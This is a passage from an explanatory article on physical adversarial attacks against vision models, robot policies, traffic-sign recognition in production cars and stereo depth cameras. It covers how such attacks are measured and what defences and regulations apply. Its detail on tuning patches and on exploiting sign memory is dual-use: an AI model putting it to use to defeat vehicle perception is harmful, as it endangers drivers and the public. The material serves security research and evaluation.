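| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random patch served as a control, so this is stronger evidence than the tests without one, and the optimised patch clearly transferred to all four unseen models. But position mattered nearly as much as the pattern. With the same patch elsewhere on the table, π0 completed between 50.5% and 82.5% of its tasks. All five models also performed the same simulated tasks, so they had probably learned from similar data, and a robot trained in a different setting might share fewer weaknesses with the surrogate. The researchers report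 that printed copies disrupted a real robot, but all the success rates in their main results come from the simulator.

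## Measuring where a physical attack works

The patch that disrupted five simulated robots worked well under the object the robots had to move and less well elsewhere on the table. Most physical attacks also depend on distance, angle or light, so a single success rate partly reflects where the researchers put the camera. The success rate also includes errors the model would have made without the attack.

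### Attack gain and the operational envelope

To separate the errors that an attack causes from those the model would make anyway, Yuan and Zhang subtract one error rate from the other and call the result the attack gain:

$$\mathrm{AG}(B) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adv}}(B) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{benign}}(B)$$

- $B$ is a set of viewing conditions, such as all views from one to three metres away.
- $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of those views in which the model makes the error the attacker wants.
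- $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{benign}}$ is the share in which it makes the same error on the unaltered object.

The stop sign that Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed in 2017 had a gain of 80 percentage points in front of trees, but about −1 in front of the sky, where Faster R-CNN also missed most ordinary stop signs.

Errors on unaltered objects are common when a test includes difficult conditions. *ALLUDE* reports a simulated test of 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack, and a plain success rate would have counted all 14 as successful attacks.

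However, the detector's own misses limit attack gain. If it misses 40% of unaltered objects at some distance, even a perfect hiding attack gains only 60 points there. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this limit by counting only the signs that the detector finds without a patch. A perfect attack then scores 100% at any distance, but at long range the score may be based on very few signs. For a targeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes, the choice between the two measures hardly matters, because the classifier rarely gives an unaltered object the attacker's label.

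Neither measure separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. Separating them requires a second control, such as the random patch in Liu, Lin and colleagues' robot test.

Even a correct gain is an average over the views that the tester chose. Yuan and Zhang therefore try to measure the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed physical attack succeeds:

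$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ is one viewing condition, $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions under study, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In their work, $\theta$ covers the camera's direction, its position relative to the object, and its zoom and centring. They can't test every condition, so they divide the range into bins and report a success rate for each. Researchers collect the images in four main ways.

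### Patches pasted into images

The easiest way to test a patch is to paste it into existing images in software, usually after rotating, resizing or warping it. This allows thousands of tests, and anyone who optimises a patch with expectation over transformation (EOT) already has the code.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how well digitally pasting a patch predicts a real patch's effect on YOLOv3, a 2018 detector. They photographed a printed patch in one indoor scene and reproduced each change digitally. Rotation affected both patches similarly, though the digital one was stronger throughout. The patch tolerated about 40 degrees of rotation around two axes but only about 20 around the third.

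Light was much harder to reproduce. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness, but the printed one lost its effect once the image was so bright that colour values reached their maximum. The exposure was fixed in this test, whereas an automatic camera would have adjusted it. Under coloured light, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one, so the digital test made the attack look far more effective than it was. This gap remained even after the researchers had trained a small network to find the best-matching colour settings.

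Some researchers film or render a scene with a plain placeholder, then paste the patch over it in each frame, which adds another source of error. According to *ALLUDE*, misplacing the patch's corners by a couple of pixels can make it look very different from one frame to the next, which would not happen with a solid object.

### Collections of photographs

Hingun and colleagues made pasting more realistic by fitting each patch to a real sign in a street photograph. Their benchmark, REAP, covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 images. For each sign, they found four reference points on its outline (three if it was triangular) and used them to tilt and scale the patch. They then adjusted the patch's colours with

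$$P' = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where $P$ is the original patch and $P'$ the adjusted one. They set $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ to the distance from there to the 80th, so a patch on a dim, low-contrast sign also becomes dim and low in contrast.

The REAP paper compares its benchmark with a simpler test that pastes patches onto one standard picture of each sign and places the sign on random backgrounds. The table gives attack success rates from the version of REAP with 11 sign classes. The small patch is a 25-centimetre square, and the large patch is a pair of rectangles with four times the area in total.

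| Detector | Small, simple test | Small, REAP | Large, simple test | Large, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overestimated the attack's success for every detector, especially with small patches, and ranked the sign classes differently. Some of the gap arises because the simple test used the same standard picture of each sign for both optimising and testing. Lighting explains some of it too. When Hingun and colleagues left out the colour adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

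REAP's patches are still digital. To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch, but they compared the patches' positions and colours, not the detectors' responses.

For the *APRICOT* collection, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave 60 printed patches to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 phone pictures of them in public places. Each patch was an appearing attack, meant to make a detector report one of ten objects, such as an apple or a suitcase. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended detection in 50% of images when pasted in digitally, but in only 17% of the photographs.

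Most people would blame the camera and the printer for that drop, but the breakdown by size suggests another reason:

| Patch's share of the image | Pasted | Photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 7% of 100 | 15% of 333 |
| 10 to 20% | 64% of 120 | 100% of 9 |
| Over 20% | 83% of 80 | 100% of 2 |

The photographed patches did better in every row. Their overall rate was lower because the volunteers stood farther away, so nearly all their photographs are in the first row, while two-thirds of the pasted patches were larger. Size also explains much of the drop for the other two detectors, though their photographed patches did not do better in every row. Printing may still weaken the patches, but we can't tell by how much from the overall rates.

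Braunegg and colleagues also found that the detector reported an object of any class at the patch's position in 43% of the same photographs. The detector often labelled square patches "kite" and round ones "doughnut", as it might label an ordinary colourful square or disc. APRICOT has no matching photographs of ordinary printed shapes, so nobody can calculate the attack gain.

A fixed collection also cannot provide views that were not photographed. Only 1.5% of the photographs, about 15, show the patch at more than 45 degrees, and annotators estimated the angles by eye.

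### Driving simulators

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a view exactly, with and without the attack, and choose the weather. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the CARLA simulator in *PADetBench* to test 23 attacks on 48 detectors. They rendered 7,200 images for each attack in the main comparison, varying the weather, distance, angle and location, and included unaltered objects and random noise as controls.

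Most attacks on person detectors reduced the share of people found by less than 20%. The most effective was the repeating fabric pattern that Hu, Huang and colleagues designed to work from all sides. Attacks on vehicle detectors were more effective. ACTIVE reduced the share of cars found by more than 70% for some detectors, but the YOLO models, the newest of which dates from 2023, were mostly robust.

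These results were weaker than those in the original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions. Patches designed around real photographs may also suit CARLA's graphics poorly, so their low scores don't prove that they would fail on a real person. *ALLUDE* reports a similar result for three car camouflages, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, which all weakened when the weather varied and the camera moved along a continuous path.

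A simulator can also test a complete driving system. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) scores attacks by whether the simulated car finishes its route and stays in its lane. But CARLA's streets don't match any particular real place, and Liu and colleagues gave this as the reason their camouflage did worse on a model car.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

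AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, combines a real location with a movable camera. It builds a 3D model of the scene with Gaussian splatting, as Lou and colleagues did for cars. The researchers optimise a patch for one photograph, called the anchor view, and then add the patch to the 3D model.

The last step is difficult because only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like, and many 3D arrangements would look right from there, including one where the patch floats in front of the sign. To avoid this, AdvScene fits a plane to the object's visible surface, keeps the new coloured blobs close to it, and penalises any change outside the patch in other views.

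Yuan and Zhang checked the result on seven real scenes with about 305 images each. The objects were three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached a printed copy of the patch to each object, photographed it from many positions and rendered the model from the same positions. For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene. The table shows how often a Vision Transformer, a classifier design from 2020, output the attacker's chosen label.

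| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Warped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
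| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The third row is the clearest evidence against warped patches. In close, steeply angled views, they succeeded about 60% of the time, while the real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang think this is because pasting preserves a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when viewed from the side.

AdvScene's reported 99.30% agreement between renders and photographs is just 100 minus the difference between the two averages in the last row. It doesn't show that the attack succeeded in the same views. The warped patches score 93.54% by the same measure, despite being wrong by 60 points in one bin. If the eight bins count equally, the average error is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the warped patches. This comparison is more informative and still favours AdvScene.

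Beyond three metres, AdvScene overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points. The warped patches underestimated it by 11 to 12 points, so they were more accurate at this range. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the 3D model matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they rely mainly on near and medium distances in the rest of their analysis.

The highest physical success rate, 66.89%, is also hard to explain, because it comes from views at more than 45 degrees. Each bin combines photographs of different objects, so one or two unusual scenes might have raised the rate.

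### Eighty-seven more scenes

Yuan and Zhang then rebuilt 59 scenes of everyday objects from the CO3D dataset and 28 driving scenes from Waymo's dataset. They varied nine properties of the view, such as distance, height and zoom, using 91 values for each. With three versions of image noise, this made 2,457 views per scene.

In the object scenes, targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and failed quickly as the camera moved away or to the side. Rolling the camera had much less effect because it barely changes the patch's size and shape in the image. Untargeted and hiding attacks worked over a wider range, but their gain also fell as the camera moved from the anchor view. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at unfavourable distances and steep angles. Round and square patches performed similarly.

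The driving-scene tests covered only hiding attacks, mainly on roadside signs. The envelope of viewpoints where the attack worked was lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side and moving the camera one way makes the view more oblique. The envelope also differed between the two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, so a patch that fools both from the anchor view may fool only one from other viewpoints.

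These nine sweeps each changed one property at a time, so they can't show what happens when properties change together, such as when a view is both distant and oblique. The physical comparison also gives little support to exact figures for the driving scenes, because it used a classifier and was least accurate beyond three metres, where drivers see most road signs.

The envelopes may be narrow partly because Yuan and Zhang optimised each patch for a single photograph, whereas Brown and colleagues averaged over many images. When Yuan and Zhang moved a patch to another scene with the same kind of object, such as a different book, its success rate fell almost to that of a clean object.

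### Which parts of the attack matter

Yuan and Zhang used the same 3D models to measure how much each common technique widens the envelope. EOT widened it most, but only when it covered a wide enough range of transformations. EOT with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of 5% did little better than no EOT, while rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original were enough. The stronger settings also averaged over more views per step (8 or 16 instead of 4), so less noisy gradients may account for some of the improvement.

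Most of the benefit came from the geometric changes. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression, or only for a low-resolution camera, almost never worked, but adding these effects to the geometric changes helped the patch work over a wider range of distances.

This doesn't mean that an attacker can ignore light. Their test views varied the geometry but not the lighting, so the test could hardly measure the benefit of a patch that survives changes in brightness. Hingun and colleagues found that light mattered more than geometry, using street photographs with real variation in light.

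The result for the non-printability score has a similar problem. The score made no consistent difference at any of four weights, but the 3D model contains the digital patch, including colours that a printer would change, so a penalty on unprintable colours could not help. The test does show that the penalty does little to weaken the attack. The smoothness penalty, total variation, brought small gains near the best distances and angles. A penalty on the size of the colour changes had almost no effect on the envelope, so an attacker could make a patch less conspicuous without losing much range.

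### What a sound physical test should report

A sound test reports a success rate for each combination of distance, angle and light, along with the error rates for the unaltered object and for an ordinary patch of the same size in the same positions. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. They showed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard people, which kept the pose and the patch's position constant. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down, and repeated the tests with a black screen and with random noise.

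The detector became less confident about the cardboard people as the camera moved away, even with the control images. The patches' effect also tended to shrink, but with large, unexplained spikes at some distances. A test at only one or two distances could easily miss these spikes or mistake them for the general result. A screen emits its own light and uses no ink, so a complete test would repeat some of the views with a printed patch.

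Each combination of conditions also needs enough trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 for each distance and angle, which is more than most studies, but even ten successes in 20 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes tests of 30 patches at three distances, five light levels and angles from −90 to 90 degrees, in 540 photographs. That averages 18 per patch, barely enough to cover each pairing of distance and light once. The results can show overall trends, such as weaker attacks in brighter light, but not the range of conditions under which any one patch works. Consecutive video frames add less information than the same number of independent trials, so researchers should also say how many separate drives,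 prints and objects they used.

Readers also need the detector's version and confidence threshold, the camera's exposure setting and whether anyone cropped the images, since these can change the result even if the patch stays the same. A sound test also includes the conditions in which the attack failed. Bagley and colleagues physically tested their patches on detectors they had not optimised them for, but left out the results because they were "not good enough to be reported".

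## From wrong predictions to failures of deployed systems

Even a complete table of success rates by distance, angle and light shows only how often a model's prediction for a single frame is wrong. A car's camera takes around 20 frames a second, and other software combines the predictions from these frames before the car brakes. An attack may therefore cause wrong predictions on most frames without affecting the car, or cause only a few and still make it stop.

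### From a frame to the brakes

In a typical driving system, the detector passes its bounding boxes to a tracker. The planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and speed, and the controller turns the plan into steering and braking. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, sets two conditions for an error to affect how the car drives. The error must change something the planner uses, such as whether an obstacle exists or where the lane runs. The resulting plan must then change the car's motion without a later control or safety override cancelling the change.

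A tracker usually accepts an object only after a few detections in a row, and drops it only after several misses in a row. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, requires four detections and six misses, which take 0.2 and 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second. One research tracker drops an object only after 40 misses, or two seconds at the same frame rate. A hiding attack must therefore cause an unbroken run of misses, because a single detection can restart the count.

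Other sensors may also contradict the camera. Radar and lidar can measure an obstacle regardless of its colours, though neither can read a speed limit sign. The driver may also notice the error if there is time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

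### Stop signs in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a self-driving car fail to stop. They printed full-size signs using the stickers Eykholt and colleagues designed to fool detectors and two later attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They filmed each sign from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often a detector found it in each distance band. In a driving simulator, they then dropped detections at random to match those rates and passed the rest to a standard tracker, planner and controller.

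The detectors missed the altered signs in 5 to 71% of cases, depending on the attack and the detector. But the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs of each attack at each speed (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

The detection rates at each distance largely explain this. The table shows the results for the attack with the highest average success, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers against YOLOv2.

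| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71% is the average miss rate over nine bands of distance, and in five of them YOLOv2 could not detect an ordinary stop sign either. An ordinary sign would have a miss rate of 66% by the same measure, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Most of that increase came within ten metres of the sign, about the distance the car needs to stop from 25 miles per hour. Between 10 and 20 metres, where the car still had time to react, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

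The simulation may underestimate the attacks, because it drops each frame's detection independently, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. The zero result also depended on the tracker and braking settings. When Wang, Luo and colleagues varied these for the FTE attack at 35 miles per hour, the car ran the stop sign in 18% of runs on average, and only when it braked gently.

They then designed SysAdv, which changes the distribution of sizes used in EOT. Earlier attacks drew the sign's apparent size uniformly from a range, but a camera on a moving car sees some sizes much more often than others. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s$ pixels wide, where

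$$s = \frac{fL}{D}, \qquad p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

- $f$ is the camera's focal length, in pixels.
- $p(s)$ is the share of frames in which the sign has size $s$, if the car moves at constant speed.

A distant sign grows slowly in the camera's image as the car approaches, so the camera takes many frames in which the sign is small. A sign that appears 100 pixels wide at 10 metres appears 50 pixels wide at 20 metres, where it takes four times as many frames to grow by one pixel. SysAdv samples sign sizes in proportion to the number of frames at each size. It leaves out distances at which the car could no longer stop and distances at which the detector would rarely find an ordinary sign.

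With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the combination of attack and speed. The rate was about 20% with only the first change and about 28% with only the second. They also improved Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt, raising the rate of simulated collisions with a pedestrian from 47% to 82%. The original shirt's 47% suggests that older attacks can sometimes affect a whole system, but the comparison doesn't include a collision rate for an ordinary shirt.

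### Four production cars

Much of the same group then tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all of which can recognise some traffic signs and show them to the driver. They had no access to the cars' recognition systems, so they optimised each attack on YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN and relied on it transferring to the cars.

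They put altered stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park and drove past each one three times. A hiding attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign in all three runs.

One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both. That makes five combinations of car and sign, each tested with three attacks and two surrogates, for 30 in total. The table shows how many combinations had any success.

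| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. But in the other two combinations, which both involved the second car's stop-sign recognition, the attack worked in all three runs, so the low average understates how vulnerable that car's stop-sign recognition is.

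The original transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. The stickers had the lowest rate but fooled a production car. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled one unnamed production car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination. Three failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a true rate as low as 37%. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but for four of those brands they tested only one model.

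A successful attack here means only that a symbol was missing from the display. A driver watching the road can still read the altered sign, so the danger is greater for drivers who rely on the display and for cars that act on it automatically.

### Signs that a car remembers

While investigating why the attacks did so badly, Wang, Xie and colleagues discovered that some of the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location, which they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, although a tracker normally forgets an object within about three seconds.

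This makes hiding a sign much harder and inventing one much easier. Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to detect a sign, and one detection is enough for it to remember. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance has to work all ten times:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

So it succeeds in about 35% of drives. A false sign that fools the detector only 20% of the time needs to do so just once:

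$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

It succeeds in about 89% of drives. This figure again simplifies by treating the ten chances as independent. If all ten always had the same outcome, the two rates would stay at 90% and 20%. The real rates probably lie between those and the ones calculated assuming independence.

The researchers' own metrics use the same calculation but let the attack's success vary with distance:

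$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

- $\mathrm{SysHA}$ and $\mathrm{SysAA}$ are the estimated success rates of hiding and appearing attacks over a whole approach.
- $d$ is the distance over which the detector can find an ordinary sign, divided into $n$ equal segments.
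- $f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{\,i}$ and $f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{\,i}$ are the shares of frames in segment $i$ in which each kind of attack works.
- $v$ is the car's speed.
- $t$ is the time the car needs to memorise a sign.

The exponent is the number of chances in each segment. If an attack never works in the nearer half of the approach and always works in the farther half, its average success rate over frames is 50%. SysAA is then 100%, but SysHA is 0% because the car will detect the sign in the nearer half.

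The table shows the results of applying SysHA to printed stop signs at distances up to 30 metres. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors that were not used to create the attacks.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
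| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The white-box stickers worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and these close-range failures were enough to give them a poor score. SIB's false stop sign showed the opposite pattern. In the white-box test, its average over frames was about a third of the hiding attack's, but its SysAA was 87.6%, and 64.2% after transfer.

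These numbers are rough because nobody outside the manufacturers knows how quickly the cars memorise a sign. The researchers averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, so it gets about 54 chances to memorise the sign at the shortest time and fewer than three at the longest.

Speed matters just as much, and the rooftop tests took place at only 5 miles per hour. If a car can detect a sign from 50 metres away and needs a second to store it in memory, it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 miles per hour and fewer than four at 30. By the same formula, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time would succeed on 9% of drives at 5 miles per hour and 68% at 30. The rooftop tests may therefore have made the cars look more resistant than they would be on the road. Memory also can't fully explain the cars' resistance, since the one car without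 it resisted every attack.

Later evidence fits the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that detectors read as traffic signs. They tested the pictures on two production cars, driving each scenario ten times. The cars displayed the false sign, either a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning about children crossing, in 97% of drives. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that such a picture contained a real sign. The researchers report no drives past an ordinary picture of similar shape and colour, so they can't say how often the cars would have made the mistake anyway.

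Ma and colleagues also tested false stop signs in a driving simulator. The car stopped for their signs in all ten runs, but never for SIB's. When the signs were printed and tested in the real world, the detector recognised theirs from up to 30 metres away and SIB's only from about 15, which Ma and colleagues think was too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection may be enough to put a symbol on a dashboard, but to change how the car drives, it must come early enough for the car to act on it.

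### Stripes that shift the distance

An error in estimated distance can affect braking even if the car correctly recognises the object ahead. In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to cause such errors in stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two images taken side by side. They did not need gradients or a surrogate model.

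A stereo system finds each point of the scene in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. Closer objects shift more:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

- $Z$ is the distance to the point.
- $f$ is the focal length, in pixels.
- $B$ is the distance between the two cameras.
- $d$ is the shift between the images, in pixels, called the disparity.

Stripes make the matching ambiguous because each one looks like its neighbours. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a surface 7 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels and the software matches a stripe to its neighbour, the measured disparity becomes 8 or 16 pixels, and the estimated distance becomes 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

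Bhupathiraju and colleagues found the weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. Typical errors may be much smaller.

In a driving test with real equipment, researchers triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework with a half-second attack that projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The pattern made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. At that speed a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second, so a safety system can't wait for many more frames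 before it reacts to a real obstacle.

A repeating pattern doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a test in which a simply repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the fault to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, so the pattern's spacing may have to suit the camera. Sara Rampazzi, who led the study, points out that the same error can occur without an attacker, for example when a camera is pointed at a striped fence. Manufacturers would therefore have reason to fix it even if nobody used it as an attack.

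### The wrapped car at DEF CON

In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a car wrapped in an adversarial pattern at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern and driven it past a camera made by Flock, whose products read number plates and record what vehicles look like. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising a vehicle at all.

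TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports the researcher's claims that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. He said of the test on the Yaris, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* noted that the evidence at that point was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

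The video, described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), shows a weaker result. The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car when only the bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. It stopped triggering only after the team covered the windows too. By Swearingen's account, the camera doesn't save a photograph when its confidence is below 75%.

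Carscoops does not report the number of drives or mention any test with an ordinary patterned wrap over the same bodywork and windows. Covering the windows hides a feature that makes a car look like a car, so the optimised pattern may account for only part of the effect. Unlike the drives, the 31 million tests ran against software that Swearingen could query as often as he liked. Even if the wrap works reliably, it makes the car very easy for people to spot, and it blocks the driver's view through the side windows.

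Swearingen defends the project on privacy grounds. He wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked", and says he felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might identify him. Drivers in the United States have no practical way to refuse a plate reader. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, says the cameras are supposed to make law enforcement more effective, but that their use has led to serious misuse and dangerous errors.

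The argument for police use of this software is that it can search far more video than people could watch, and can find a particular vehicle without a full plate number. A wrap that hides a protester's car would hide a stolen car or a kidnapper's equally well. Both arguments depend on a reliable way to evade the software, and the Yaris test is weak evidence that one exists. A city worried about either problem would learn more from measuring how often its cameras miss ordinary cars.

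### What deployers owe

Anyone who deploys such a system should start with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what they can see or change. NIST, the US standards institute, provides a vocabulary for this in its March 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples count as evasion attacks, which happen after training, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the model. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no requirements for products.

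A threat model for a car has to cover both hiding and appearing attacks, because making one harder can make the other easier. In the ten-chance example, suppose the car keeps a sign in memory only after three detections. The appearing attack's success rate falls from 89% to 32%, but the hiding attack's rises from 35% to 93%. The better setting depends on whether a missed sign or an unnecessary stop would do more harm on a given road.

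Deployers also need to test the whole system. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes inserting errors, such as a missing or misplaced object, between the perception software and the planner. This can identify dangerous errors without an attack that causes each one, but it can't measure how likely those errors are. Some newer systems train perception and planning together, which may leave no clear place to insert an error. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes tests in which the attack enters such a system through its camera images and the car's reactions affect the images that follow. A product test should also include drives at normal road speeds, since speed changes how many chances the car has to detect an object.

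When perception fails, the system needs a safe way to continue. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which many cars use as a last layer of safety. In its experiments, the researchers found that simple safeguards in these controllers can reduce the failures without changing the perception model. But braking hard is not always a safe fallback. The stereo attack caused hard braking, which Rampazzi warns could endanger the vehicles behind. Slowing gently while the system gathers more evidence avoids this, but leaves less distance to stop if the obstacle is real.

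When an attack works, someone also has to tell the manufacturer and eventually the public. Wang, Xie and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars and agreed not to reveal which model was which. Withholding the names gives the maker of the vulnerable car time to fix the problem and makes the attack harder to copy, but the car's owners can't tell that they are affected. The researchers don't report whether the maker fixed the problem.

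In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, and the article names adversarial examples among these attacks. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must meet these requirements, while the organisation that deploys it must follow the instructions for use and monitor how it works.

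An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The Act leaves cars to the EU's separate approval rules for vehicles, so Article 15 will not bind the maker of a sign-recognition system directly. However, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

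## Defences and how they are tested

Article 15 names adversarial examples as a threat but leaves providers to choose their own defences. Researchers have proposed many, but a good share of them failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them.

### Transforming the image first
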